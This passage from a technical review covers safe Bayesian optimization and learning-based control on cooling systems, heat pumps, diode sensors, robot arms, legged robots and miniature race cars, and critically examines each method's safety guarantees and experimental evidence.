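In *VABO*, Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) questioned whether a search should try to avoid all violations. They studied vapour-compression cooling, used in air conditioners and refrigerators, in which a compressor circulates a refrigerant that absorbs heat indoors and releases it outdoors. They sought to minimize electrical power by adjusting the expansion valve and the speeds of the indoor and outdoor fans.

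The safety constraint was an upper limit of 331 kelvin (58 °C) on the temperature of the refrigerant leaving the compressor. Excessive temperatures break down the oil, increase wear and can damage the motor's insulation. They also tend to come with high pressures, which can fatigue the metal pipes. But small, brief violations have little effect. Xu and colleagues argue that a search that allows no violations progresses slowly and may get stuck at a local optimum, while ordinary constrained optimization ignores how large the violations are. They therefore gave the search a budget for violations.

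#### How the budget works

Each violation costs the square of its size in kelvin. A budget of 10 covers one violation of 3.2 K or ten violations of 1 K, so the search can afford many small violations but few large ones. Before each trial, the algorithm keeps only the settings whose violation cost will stay within the remaining budget with probability at least 1 − ε. With a single temperature limit, this condition is equivalent to

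μ(a) + zσ(a) ≤ limit + √(remaining budget),

where μ is the predicted temperature and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to ε (2.33 for ε = 0.01). This is the usual confidence bound with a higher limit. After a violation of 2 K, a budget of 10 falls to 6, and the allowance for the next trial falls from 3.2 K to 2.4 K. Among the remaining settings, the algorithm runs the one with the highest expected power saving, multiplied by the probability that it meets the real limit.

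With a budget of 10, the search reduced power by about 9 percent in 20 trials, compared with the best of the initial safe settings. It was much faster than safe Bayesian optimization. It was also slightly faster than constrained optimization without a budget, which had a total violation cost more than ten times as high. Raising the budget to 20 brought little further benefit.

Even with a violation budget of zero, the method of Xu and colleagues found better settings sooner than safe Bayesian optimization. Some of its speed therefore came from a better choice of trials rather than from permitted violations, which weakens the case for tolerating them. They suggest that safe Bayesian optimization wastes trials on enlarging its safe set, whereas their method enlarges the set only when this helps the optimization. GoOSE has a similar aim and keeps the safety certificate.

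#### Adding the weather

*Violation-Aware Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Controller Performance Optimization with Unmodeled Constraints* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2024) adds outdoor temperature and humidity to the model. It also caps the violation cost of any single trial and releases the total violation budget gradually. Any unspent budget carries over, so after several cautious trials the next one can take more risk.

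In a test with repeating artificial weather, this method used about 12 percent less power on average than fixed settings. Safe Bayesian optimization barely improved on the fixed settings. Constrained optimization without a budget exceeded the temperature limit by more than 150 K, which would probably destroy a real compressor. In a test using recorded weather from a July afternoon in Zurich, the largest violation was below 0.5 K with the budget and at least 2 K without it.

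These percentages come from a simulation. Both studies used a model with 12,114 differential equations that the researchers had validated against a real cooling system. They caution that the numerical results do not represent any product.

The weather test also covered only about 1.5 °C of variation in outdoor temperature. The model's lengthscale for outdoor temperature was 1 °C, so readings taken at 30 °C have a correlation of about 1 percent with the outcome at 27 °C. The algorithm would therefore have to relearn most of its model whenever the temperature changed by a few degrees.

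The budget theorem guarantees little over a long run. If the GP is right, the probability of staying within the budget is at least the product of (1 − ε) over all trials. Xu and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in the 2024 study and changed the settings every three minutes. Five hours at that rate is 100 trials, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 37 percent. The true probability may be much higher, because most trials should carry less risk than the maximum allowed.

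### A real heat pump in a climatic chamber

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, tuned a heat pump while it cooled the cabin of a battery electric car. The car stood in a climatic chamber where the researchers could set the temperature and humidity. They tuned only the subcooling target, which is how far the liquid refrigerant should cool below its boiling point. More subcooling lets the refrigerant absorb more heat but also makes the compressor work harder, so efficiency peaks at an intermediate target.

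The safety constraint limited the refrigerant pressure after the compressor. The certificate differs from SafeOpt's because the GP models only the efficiency. A barrier function, whose value rises as the pressure approaches its limit, restricts how far the next trial may move. The heat pump's existing safety software handled two other limits.

Each trial required the subcooling to stay within 1 °C of its target for two minutes, and the algorithm then averaged the efficiency over one minute. Every search started from 15 °C of subcooling, which was known to be safe.

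| Chamber conditions | Pressure limit (kPa) | Best subcooling (°C) | Subcooling at the pressure limit (°C) | Subcooling found (°C) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 1,900 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 7 |
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 2,100 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 15.3 | 8 |
| 40 °C, 30% humidity | 2,300 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 15.15 | 7 |

No trial exceeded the pressure limit, and in all three cases the final efficiency was within 2 percent of the best possible value. Such evidence from a complete machine is rare, but this was a mild test of safety because the starting point was already within 1 °C of the optimum and the limit was at least 6 °C away from it. In the first search, the algorithm treated 18 °C as the upper end of its safe range after three trials, so it was unlikely to approach the limit.

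The search also relied on earlier measurements. Garg and colleagues had swept the subcooling from 3 to 30 °C, including values beyond the first pressure limit, to find the true optimum for comparison. They then used these data to fix the GP's kernel parameters. On a new machine, the parameters would have to come from another source.

The efficiency gain over the manufacturer-style lookup table was small because the table's settings were already within 2 percent of the optimum. In the hottest condition, they were slightly better than those the algorithm found. The main benefit was shorter development time. The researchers calculate that it fell by 69 percent because engineers no longer had to build a detailed model and tune the controller on it first.

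### Diode sensors that degrade during the test

Extreme heat permanently changes an electronic device, so every trial affects the next, whereas the heat pump gives roughly the same result at the same setting an hour later. In *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning*, Fébba, Callahan and colleagues (2026) applied a certified method to such a device, a gallium-oxide diode that senses temperature and hydrogen. They tested it on an automated laboratory station at 350 to 550 °C in up to 800 parts per million of hydrogen.

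The goal was to learn how the diode degrades, not to find an optimum. An algorithm that measured only where its model was most uncertain could go straight to the harshest conditions and destroy the diode before collecting much data. The researchers needed a safety measurement that would worsen before the diode failed, so they chose the rectification ratio, which is the forward current divided by the reverse leakage current. A falling ratio usually means the diode's junction is breaking down.

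#### Certifying a trial of unknown length

The GP's inputs were temperature, hydrogen concentration and elapsed time. The station measures only after the temperature, gas flow and current have settled, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. The algorithm therefore computed the lower bound for a range of possible completion times and required the bound to meet the limit at 95 percent or more of them. It used β = 3.5, so if the model is right, the chance that the true ratio is below its bound at any one time is about 0.02 percent.

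Each new condition also had to be within 25 °C and 100 parts per million of one that had already given a safe reading. These limits doubled after the first few trials.

Other choices weakened the certificate. The program refitted the kernel after every trial, which Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against. If no condition was certified, it multiplied β by 0.85 and tried again. Two such reductions raise the nominal risk about 25-fold, to 0.6 percent. In the model, ageing also depends only on elapsed time, although an hour at 550 °C presumably damages a diode more than an hour at 350 °C.

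#### One violation, then deliberate stress

The first 100 trials used a fixed lower limit, and one reading fell below it. Three of the four voltage sweeps in that trial gave very low ratios, while the trials just before and after were normal. Fébba and colleagues conclude that the measurement was faulty and the diode was not in danger. The recorded value still violates the limit, and one violation in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 0.03 and 5 percent. The limit itself is unclear because the paper's parameter list gives a ratio of 150 and a figure caption gives 50.

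In the next 100 trials, the researchers lowered the limit step by step towards a ratio of 1, at which the diode no longer rectifies. They wanted data on a failing device, so they expected violations of the original limit, which occurred in 24 trials. Nine trials also fell below the lowered limit that applied at the time, which the researchers attribute to the diode's continuing degradation. Halfway through this phase, the limit came so close to 1 that the algorithm stopped checking safety.

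The diode survived the first phase well enough to provide a long series of usable measurements. It is harder to judge how much damage the certificate prevented, because the researchers did not run a comparable search without it. They kept a diode from another batch at a constant 400 °C for more than 1,000 hours, but the hydrogen schedule was preset, so that test doesn't show what an uncertified search would have done.

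### Which tests used real equipment

Simulation is common in this field, and two further studies used it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) built a simulator for heating systems in buildings. *Vehicle Cabin Climate MPC Parameter Tuning Using Constrained Contextual Bayesian Optimization (C-CMES)* (2023) tuned a car's climate controller for different air flows in simulation and left tests on a physical vehicle to future work.

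| Study | System | Where the trials ran |
|---|---|---|
| Fiducioso and colleagues | Room heating | Simulation with recorded weather |
| Wang and colleagues | Building climate | Simulation |
| *Bayesian Optimization with Structured Measurements* | Building heating | Simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Building heat pump | Simulation |
| *Vehicle Cabin Climate MPC Parameter Tuning* | Car cabin climate | Simulation |
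| Xu and colleagues | Cooling system, no weather input | Simulation |
| Xu and colleagues | Cooling system, changing weather | Simulation, partly with recorded weather |
| Garg and colleagues | Car heat pump | Real car in a climatic chamber |
| Fébba and colleagues | Diode sensor | Real device on a laboratory station |

None of these trials took place in an occupied building, a chemical reactor or a working process plant. In both hardware tests, the equipment controlled the surrounding conditions, so neither shows how well a certificate holds when the weather changes on its own.

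Garg and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has few real-world applications because it is difficult to keep the system safe, limit the time spent on experiments, and obtain the system models that many methods need. Zhang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning may also need large amounts of data, which favors using an accurate simulator. Safe Bayesian optimization needs far fewer trials, but 50 trials at one a day still take up a large part of a heating season.

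## Leaving the first safe region with a backup controller on robot arms and legged robots

All the SafeOpt-type searches described so far had to stay in the safe region connected to their seed, even if a better one lay beyond a gap of unsafe settings. Such gaps occur, for example, in linear control loops that are stable at low and high gains but unstable in between.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) traces this limitation to two features of SafeOpt. SafeOpt models safety as depending only on the settings, not on the state of the machine, and it assumes that nobody can intervene once a trial has begun. But a computer can measure a robot's position and speed many times a second, and it often has time to switch controllers before anything goes wrong. GoSafe extends SafeOpt by relying on this switch when it tries settings that have no safety certificate.

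### How GoSafe tests an uncertified setting

GoSafe adds the robot's starting state to the inputs of the GP. The state is a list of numbers that describes the motion at one moment, such as the angles and angular velocities of a pendulum. The safe set then contains pairs of gains and states. If the pair (a, x) is in the set, a robot that starts in state x with gains a should stay within every limit, so the gains a can also serve as a backup controller for any other trial that reaches state x.

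The search has three stages:

1. **Local search.** GoSafe runs ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting state until the safe set stops growing and the best setting in it is clear.
2. **Learning where recovery works.** It runs certified pairs with other starting states, choosing those that could enlarge the safe set. This shows from which states a known controller can keep the robot safe.
3. **Global search.** It tries the most uncertain setting outside the safe set, from a starting state that has a backup. The computer checks the state at every measurement and switches to a backup when the robot reaches the border of the recoverable states.

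If a global trial finishes without switching to the backup controller, GoSafe adds its setting to the safe set and explores the new region with the first two stages. If the backup takes over, GoSafe puts the setting aside. The interrupted trial might have stayed within the limits, so GoSafe later checks whether a larger safe set would have let it continue. The second stage comes before the third because a robot with few known backups would have to interrupt nearly every global trial.

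### What the backup guarantee assumes

Baumann and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee as for SafeOpt. The proof needs SafeOpt's conditions and some further ones about recovery.

The measured state must contain everything that determines how the robot will move next under a given controller. If the motors are weaker when hot and the state does not include their temperature, a backup that worked from some position and speed with cool motors may fail from the same position and speed with hot ones. The safety margin must also change with the state at a rate no greater than a known Lipschitz constant, so that a backup that works from one state also works from nearby states.

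The computer must also detect the border in time. GoSafe's theory assumes continuous monitoring, but real measurements arrive at intervals, so in practice the algorithm switches to the backup controller some distance before the border. The right distance depends on the sampling rate and on how fast the robot can move.

The backup is less independent than an accelerator's interlock. In GoSafe, the same GP certifies the settings and determines which states are recoverable. If the GP's lengthscales are too long, the backup may trigger too late while the algorithm is running an uncertified setting.

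GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best setting overall only if the motion under that setting stays within the states from which the algorithm can learn to recover. A good but fast controller that passes through unfamiliar states will trigger the backup every time, so GoSafe will never accept it.

### Balancing a Furuta pendulum

The first hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole that swings freely at the arm's end. The researchers tuned two gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's. The safety constraints kept both angles within 90 degrees of their central positions. Each gain ranged from 0 to 1 with a lengthscale of 0.01, so the search space was 100 lengthscales wide in each direction, compared with 14 for the first quadrotor.

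The computer received 50 measurements a second, whereas 1,000 is typical in robotics. To compensate, it switched to the backup controller early, when the certified margin, which can never exceed 90 degrees, fell below 1 radian (57 degrees).

GoSafe used 20 trials for local search and 100 to learn where recovery works. In the global stage, it always began from the normal starting state, a shortcut that saves trials. Most global trials triggered the backup, but one eventually revealed a second safe region. The best controller there scored slightly higher than the best one in the first region. The pole never fell in any of several complete runs.

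The researchers also tried expected improvement with constraints (EIC), a method without a certified safe set. It multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting is safe.

| Method | Lengthscale | Trials | Falls or other failures | Best controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (the first stage of GoSafe) | 0.01 | 20 | None | Best in the first region |
| GoSafe | 0.01 | More than 120 | None | Slightly better |
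| EIC, two runs | 0.1 | 28 and 18 to find its best controller | 10 and 7 | Similar to GoSafe's |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the backup. The researchers gave EIC a lengthscale ten times as long to speed up its search, and longer lengthscales also lead to bolder steps. Some of its failures may therefore come from the lengthscale rather than the missing certificate.

The implementation also departs from the theory in how it handles interrupted trials. After each one, the program entered zero into the GP for both the score and the safety margin, although neither had been measured. The zeros sensibly discourage further trials nearby, but they may create abrupt drops next to good settings, and such drops are very unlikely under the kernel.

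### How GoSafeOpt handles a robot arm

GoSafe's second stage is impractical for most robots because it searches a grid of states. The hand of a robot arm has three position coordinates and three velocities, so a grid with 20 levels for each has 64 million states to consider for every setting. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to learn backups without exploring these states.

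GoSafeOpt assumes that the robot's next movement depends only on its present state and controller. Suppose a trial with gains a ends safely after passing through 500 measured states. If the robot reaches any of these states during a later trial, switching to gains a will make it repeat the rest of the safe motion. One local trial therefore provides backups for 500 states without further trials. GoSafeOpt stores the states from every safe trial together with the gains, and it alternates between local and global search with no separate recovery stage.

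During a global trial, the robot will rarely pass through exactly the same states as before. The computer therefore lets the trial continue only if it can find a stored state x_s, with gains a_s, for which

l(a_s) ≥ L(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ).

Here l(a_s) is the certified safety margin of the stored trial, x is the robot's current state, and L is the Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the margin can shrink with distance from the stored state. Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements.

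Ignoring velocities, suppose a stored trial has a certified clearance of 10 centimetres from a wall, and each centimetre of distance from the stored state could reduce that clearance by 2 centimetres. If the robot can move 1 centimetre between measurements, the trial may continue up to 4 centimetres from the stored state. If measurements are slower and the robot can move 3 centimetres between them, this limit falls to 2 centimetres. If it can move 5 centimetres, the limit is zero, so any departure from a stored state triggers the backup.

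The allowance for Ξ makes the switch safe. As long as the condition holds, some backup will still work wherever the robot is at the next measurement. If the condition fails at that measurement, the computer switches immediately to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

This reasoning works for limits that apply at each moment, such as the distance to an obstacle. It does not work for a limit on total energy use, because the motions before and after the switch could each stay within the limit but exceed it together. The basic proof also assumes perfect measurements of the state. For noisy measurements, Sukhija and colleagues add an extra distance to the condition and accept a small additional probability of failure.

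#### Tests on the real arm

Sukhija and colleagues used a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. Its controller pulls the hand towards a moving target point as if a spring and a damper connected them. They tuned three factors that scale the spring's stiffness, one for each direction in space. A factor of 1 corresponds to the manufacturer's controller. The search covered factors from 0 to 1.2 and started at 0.6 in all three directions.

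The robot had to follow a path accurately past a wall, and the safety constraint was a minimum distance between its hand and the wall. The computer measured the state 250 times a second and checked the backup condition 100 times a second. The lengthscales were 0.1 and the confidence multiplier β was 3.

GoSafeOpt and a swarm version of SafeOpt each ran three times, with 50 trials per run, and neither violated the constraint. If the trials were independent, zero violations in 150 trials per method would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 percent. The published example of a backup shows the arm heading for the wall and then turning away, but there is no count of how often this happened, so it is unclear how much the backups contributed to the absence of violations.

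GoSafeOpt found a considerably better controller than SafeOpt. In two of the three directions, the best factor was 1.2, the highest value in the search range. The resulting controller was stiffer than the manufacturer's and followed the path more closely.

This result does not prove that GoSafeOpt crossed an unsafe gap on the real arm, and Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show separate safe regions existed there. A change from 0.6 to 1.2 is six lengthscales, so SafeOpt may have run out of trials on the way. GoSafeOpt switched to global search after at most 20 local trials, even if the local search had not finished, so it could jump to settings that SafeOpt would have reached later.

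The hardware version also used a simpler backup condition, replacing L and Ξ with fixed limits on the distance to stored states, equivalent to about 0.35 and 0.46 lengthscales. The researchers used a simulator to find a plausible range for these limits, the kernel parameters and β, then fine-tuned the values in controlled experiments on the arm. The 50 trials per run do not include this preparation.

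#### Separate regions in simulation

A simulated arm provides clearer evidence for the main claim. In a reaching task with two settings, the researchers tested a grid of all combinations and confirmed that there was a separate safe region. GoSafeOpt found it, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, 99.9 percent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, or about four violations in 4,000. The violations occurred during local search, where the algorithm works like SafeOpt and has no backup controller. SafeOpt had no violations, but it stayed in a different region, and Sukhija and colleagues expect it would have failed similarly if it had started in the other one.

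In the second simulated task, which had four settings, EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per 200-trial run, while GoSafeOpt had none.

### Tuning a quadruped for several gaits

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Its main controller already used a model of the robot to plan the movements of the body and feet and to compute the joint torques. But the model left out joint friction and the behaviour of the motors, so these torques alone did not produce the intended motion. The researchers therefore added a correction at each joint,

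torque = planned torque + k_p × (angle error) + k_d × (speed error),

and tuned the gains k_p and k_d. On hardware there were six gains in three pairs, presumably one pair each for the hip, thigh and calf joints.

The best gains depend on the gait, so Widmer and colleagues treated the gait as a context, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done with flight speed. Five numbers describe a gait: the stride duration, the fraction of the stride that each foot spends on the ground, and the timing of three legs relative to the fourth. A trot stride lasts 0.5 seconds, with each foot on the ground for half of it, and a crawl stride lasts 1.2 seconds, with each foot on the ground for three quarters of it. Each gait needs its own safe seed, and the researchers tuned these starting gains roughly by hand.

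The safety constraint limited the difference between the planned and actual joint angles at every moment of the trial. A robot whose legs follow the plan closely is unlikely to fall, but this constraint, like the quadrotor's angular velocity limit, was only an indirect measure of crash risk.

#### Simulation and hardware results

The researchers compared the methods in simulation, running each one ten times and disturbing the joints to imitate errors in the model. None of the safe methods broke the limit, while an ordinary Bayesian optimizer broke it in 4.7 percent of trials for the trot and 8 percent for the crawl. GoSafeOpt found good trot gains faster than SafeOpt and did nearly as well as the ordinary optimizer. When the search moved on to the crawl, the versions that used the trot data found better gains than those that started afresh.

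Widmer and colleagues tuned the trot first and then the crawl on the real robot, in three separate runs. The text gives 50 learning steps for both gaits, but the learning curve extends to 100, so each gait probably had 50. No trial violated the constraint. If each run had 100 trials and the violation rates from the simulation applied, an ordinary optimizer would have caused about 19 violations in the three runs. This suggests that the certificate helped, but they did not run an ordinary optimizer on the hardware to check. They also do not report how often the backup took over.

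The tuned gains greatly reduced the errors in the joint angles. In later tests, the robot recovered from pushes and kept its balance on a slippery surface while wearing socks. With the initial gains, it crashed easily in the same conditions.

The certificate was probably less cautious on the robot than in the simulator. The lengthscales for the gains were 0.3 on hardware and 0.05 or 0.1 in simulation, so if both searches scaled the gains in the same way, the hardware search took steps three to six times as long. The published parameters for the backup rule also let the real robot move about 1.5 to 3 times as far from the stored states before the backup took over. On the other hand, the listed β is 16, which is far more cautious than the usual 2 or 3 if it is the confidence multiplier itself, as the formulas imply. If it is the squared value, as in several related papers, the multiplier is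 4.

Widmer and colleagues write that it is often unclear whether a real application meets the theoretical conditions, and that poorly chosen backup parameters can make the global search unsafe or prevent it entirely.

#### When the noise depends on the gains

GoSafeOpt's proof keeps SafeOpt's assumptions about measurement noise, which König and colleagues had relaxed for performance but not for safety. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends the safety certificate to noise that varies with the setting or has heavy tails.

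Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm draws many random noise values from a model of the noise and uses the largest as a bound. For a single measured quantity, about 460 draws give 99 percent confidence that the next noise value has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding the bound. The confidence multiplier adds a term based on the bounds from all past trials. If the bound stays constant, this term is about seven times as large after 50 trials as after one, so the certificate becomes more cautious as data accumulate. The method needs a realistic noise model and a known RKHS norm. They tested it in simulation by tuning a controller for the Franka arm.

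### A safe set from simulation for a walking biped

Cassie is a two-legged robot about the size of a person, so a fall could damage it or injure someone nearby. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) did most of the risky testing in a simulator. Hybrid zero dynamics is a technique for computing stable, repeating walking motions from a detailed model of the robot. Cassie's controller blends these motions from a library of 1,331 gaits and uses feedback gains to correct the robot's walking speed and height.

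The search began in simulation with random gains, many of which would presumably have made a real robot fall. In about 8,000 trials, it found gains for 310 combinations of forward speed, sideways speed and walking height. The researchers then commanded the simulated robot to walk at many speeds and heights and recorded the ones it reached without falling. They picked corners from these points by hand and connected them into a convex solid, which became the safe set for the real robot.

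In the hardware experiments, the robot stepped in place for ten trials at each of three walking heights. The algorithm tuned four corrections to the gains and two offsets to the commanded speed. A GP predicted whether the robot's average speed and height at the end of a trial would lie inside the solid. The algorithm chose only settings for which this was likely enough, and it had no backup controller.

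The corrections clearly reduced tracking errors and oscillations. Yang and colleagues report that the controller never produced "extreme unstable gaits", but they do not give the number of falls or violations.

This certificate is weaker than the one in SafeOpt or GoSafeOpt. The safe set describes where the simulated robot could walk with its simulation-tuned gains, but the hardware trials used a physical robot and changed the gains. The constraint also applies only after the motion has settled, and a robot can fall before then. The good result may be due more to starting from gains that already worked in an accurate simulator and changing them only slightly than to the certificate.

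In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. A backup controller, called the recovery policy, takes over when the learning policy breaks a safety condition and returns control once it predicts no further danger. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of practice, during tasks that included balancing on two legs. This is a low rate for such difficult tasks, but the falls show that a recovery policy can fail. *SafeExplorer* (2026) treats frequent failure of the recovery policy as a separate case, and its test robots include a simulated Go1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a precomputed backup with a GP model of the robot's motion to give a formal guarantee.

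### Letting a jumping robot crash

Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, took the opposite approach with Solo, a lightweight four-legged robot. They wanted it to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much makes the voltage drop and causes the control boards to shut down all the motors. The robot then lands badly and crashes. Nobody knew how much current would cause this, so they could not give SafeOpt a limit.

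A crash also leaves the optimizer without a useful measurement. Stenger and colleagues describe two common remedies: giving every crash the same bad score, or using the data recorded before the failure. A fixed score is hard to choose because the search will keep returning to the dangerous region if the score is too mild, and may also avoid good settings nearby if it is too harsh.

#### Learning the limit from successes and failures

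Marco and colleagues built a GP model of the current that can learn from both kinds of trial. After a successful jump, the model receives the measured current and the information that it was below the unknown limit c. After a crash, it learns only that the current would have been above c. The program then estimates c together with the kernel's parameters. For an untested setting, the predicted probability of success is

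P(success) = Φ((c − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the estimated limit is 112 amperes and the model predicts 104 with a standard deviation of 4, the probability is about 98 percent.

The algorithm multiplies this probability by the expected improvement, as EIC does. It can therefore choose a setting with a 50 percent chance of a crash if the expected improvement is more than twice that of a safe alternative. A certified method would exclude the risky setting regardless of its expected improvement.

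The researchers tuned four gains, two for the knees and two for the hips, over 50 jumps, ten of which failed. Between jumps 12 and 34, the search alternated between high jumps and crashes, then moved to safer settings where the robot usually jumped lower. Jump 26 was the best, and ten repetitions with its gains produced an average height of 78.4 centimetres, compared with 65 centimetres for the best earlier jump with manual tuning. Marco and colleagues call this a 34 percent improvement, which is correct when measured from the robot's resting height of 25 centimetres. The total height increased by 21 percent.

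The best gains were close to those at which the robot crashed. With them, the robot drew about 104 amperes, and the estimated limit was 112. A cautious engineer who guessed a limit of 100 amperes would have ruled them out.

#### Which approach cost less

On the Furuta pendulum, GoSafe spent 120 trials before its global search began. EIC found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in the other. If only trials and failures matter, GoSafe was preferable only if avoiding one failure was worth more than about 9 to 15 extra trials. The true threshold is higher because this rough calculation leaves out GoSafe's global trials. For a laboratory pendulum, where a failure means lifting the pole and starting again, EIC was probably the better choice.

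GoSafeOpt takes its backups from trials that the local search runs anyway. On the simulated arm with four settings, it matched EIC's performance in the same number of trials and had no failures. The only extra work needed to avoid failures in that task was choosing the kernel, the seed and the backup distances.

Crashes were acceptable on Solo because the robot is light and survived them. Marco and colleagues limit their method to cases where failure is undesirable but not catastrophic, which would exclude an arm beside a wall or a person-sized biped. In their benchmark on a function with two settings, SafeOpt's strict certificate kept every trial safe but also kept the search in its first region. Their own method could move between regions and was safe in 79 percent of trials. They could not run SafeOpt on the functions with six and ten settings because its computation grew too fast.

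The ten crashes also produced an estimated limit of 112 amperes, and a certified search needs such a limit at the start. Marco and colleagues suggest storing it for future safety mechanisms on the same robot, including those for further learning experiments.

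## Predictive control with learned error margins on race cars and mobile robots

At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) plans a short trajectory with a model of the vehicle, applies the first command, measures the new state and plans again. MPC therefore looks ahead, whereas GoSafeOpt's backup controller takes over only after a robot has strayed too far from familiar states.

A good plan requires an accurate model, but tyres near the limit of their grip and a heavy robot's wheels on loose gravel are hard to describe with equations. Researchers in Toronto and Zurich therefore trained Gaussian processes (GPs) on the errors of simple vehicle models. The GP's prediction corrects the plan, and its standard deviation determines how far the plan must stay from an obstacle or the edge of the track. The vehicle should therefore drive cautiously while its model is uncertain and faster once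 it has collected data.

### From prediction errors to a narrower track

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, describe the method in general form and test it on remote-controlled miniature race cars. The state x of a car contains its position, heading, forward and sideways speed, and yaw rate (how fast it turns). The command u contains the motor power and the steering angle. The next state is

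x_next = f(x, u) + g(x, u) + noise.

Here f is a simple physical model that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, as on a bicycle. The unknown function g contains everything that f gets wrong. The method has five steps:

1. **Collect the errors.** The program subtracts the simple model's prediction from each measured state. If the model predicted a yaw rate of 3.0 radians per second and the car turned at 2.7, the GP receives a reading of −0.3 for that combination of speeds and commands.
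2. **Plan with the corrected model.** The controller looks for the next 30 commands that take the car as far along the track as possible. It adds the GP's predicted error to the simple model at every planned step.
3. **Carry the uncertainty forward.** It computes how uncertain the car's position will be at each step of the plan.
4. **Narrow the track.** It requires the planned position to stay inside the real edge by a multiple of the predicted standard deviation.
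5. **Apply the first command.** The controller repeats the calculation 20 milliseconds later from the newly measured state.

The GP does not take the car's position as an input, because the missing forces do not depend on where the car is on the track. Readings from one corner therefore help in every corner that the car takes at a similar speed and steering angle. The GP corrects only the two speeds and the yaw rate, since the change in position follows from them by geometry.

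For a state with a single number, the third step uses the formula

σ²_next = a²σ² + s²,

where σ is the present standard deviation and s² is the variance of the GP's prediction plus that of the noise. The factor a is the slope of the corrected model, which shows how strongly a small error in the present state affects the next one. The real controller does the same calculation with matrices.

#### A worked example

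Suppose the track extends r = 20 centimetres to either side of its centre line. The tightened limit on the planned position is

r − cσ,

where σ is the predicted standard deviation in the direction in which the position is most uncertain, and c is a multiplier that plays the same role as β in SafeOpt. Position on the track has two dimensions, so c = 2 gives less than the familiar 95 percent. In two dimensions, c has to be 2.45 for a probability of 95 percent and 3.03 for 99 percent.

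| Predicted standard deviation | Limit with c = 1 (39%) | Limit with c = 2.45 (95%) | Limit with c = 3.03 (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 19.0 cm | 17.6 cm | 17.0 cm |
| 2 cm | 18.0 cm | 15.1 cm | 13.9 cm |
| 4 cm | 16.0 cm | 10.2 cm | 7.9 cm |
| 8 cm | 12.0 cm | 0.4 cm | No room left |

An uncertain model can therefore leave almost no track to drive on. Braking may help if the GP has more data at lower speeds, because σ is then smaller and the usable track is wider.

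Hewing and colleagues used c = 1 on the miniature cars, for which the formula guarantees only a 39 percent probability that the car is within the limit at a given step. The true probability is usually much higher. If the track edge is nearly straight and the plan runs along the tightened limit, the car has about a 16 percent chance of being over the real edge, the same nominal risk as at the edge of the safe set in the accelerator experiments.

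#### Starting without data

Hewing and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle to show how the margin works when the GP has no data. The simple model was linear and ignored nonlinear friction in the water. The vehicle had to raise its nose to 30 degrees, return to zero and then go to 45 degrees, without ever being more than 10 degrees below the target.

At the first change of target, the GP had no readings at the speeds the manoeuvre required, so the controller planned a wide margin. The GP then added a reading every half second and kept the latest 30. A linear predictive controller without a GP broke the angle limit twice, although it was set to respect the limit whenever its own model allowed. The researchers had fixed the GP's kernel parameters in advance, so the simulation does not show the effect of a bad choice.

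### How the approximations affect the guarantee

Doing this calculation exactly is intractable, and the miniature car needs an answer within 20 milliseconds. Hewing and colleagues chose faster approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees".

After one step, the predicted position is no longer Gaussian, because the Gaussian process model receives an uncertain input and responds to it nonlinearly. The controller still treats the position as Gaussian and linearizes the model around the planned path. This breaks the formal guarantee, since the true distribution may have a longer tail toward the wall.

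The variance formula also wrongly treats the errors as independent by adding s² at every step. The GP describes a single unknown function, so if the tyres grip less than predicted at one step, they will probably do so at the next, when the speed and steering angle have hardly changed. In their slides *Safe model-based learning for robot control*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018) stress that the errors are correlated. Suppose each of 20 steps adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres to the car's position. The total standard deviation is 2.2 centimetres if the errors are independent and 10 centimetres if the same error repeats at every step. With c = 1, the limit in the worked example would be 17.8 centimetres for independent errors but 10 for a repeated error. Assuming independence therefore breaks the guarantee too, and it may matter more than the linearization.

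Two further shortcuts save computing time. The controller replaces the full data set with ten representative points placed along the plan from the previous time step. It also computes the position uncertainty along that plan, so that the tightened limits stay fixed while it looks for a new one. Both shortcuts work well as long as the new plan resembles the old one. If the car slides and the plan changes abruptly, the uncertainty has been computed for a path that the car will no longer take. Neither shortcut has a bound on the resulting error, so the controller loses any strict guarantee.

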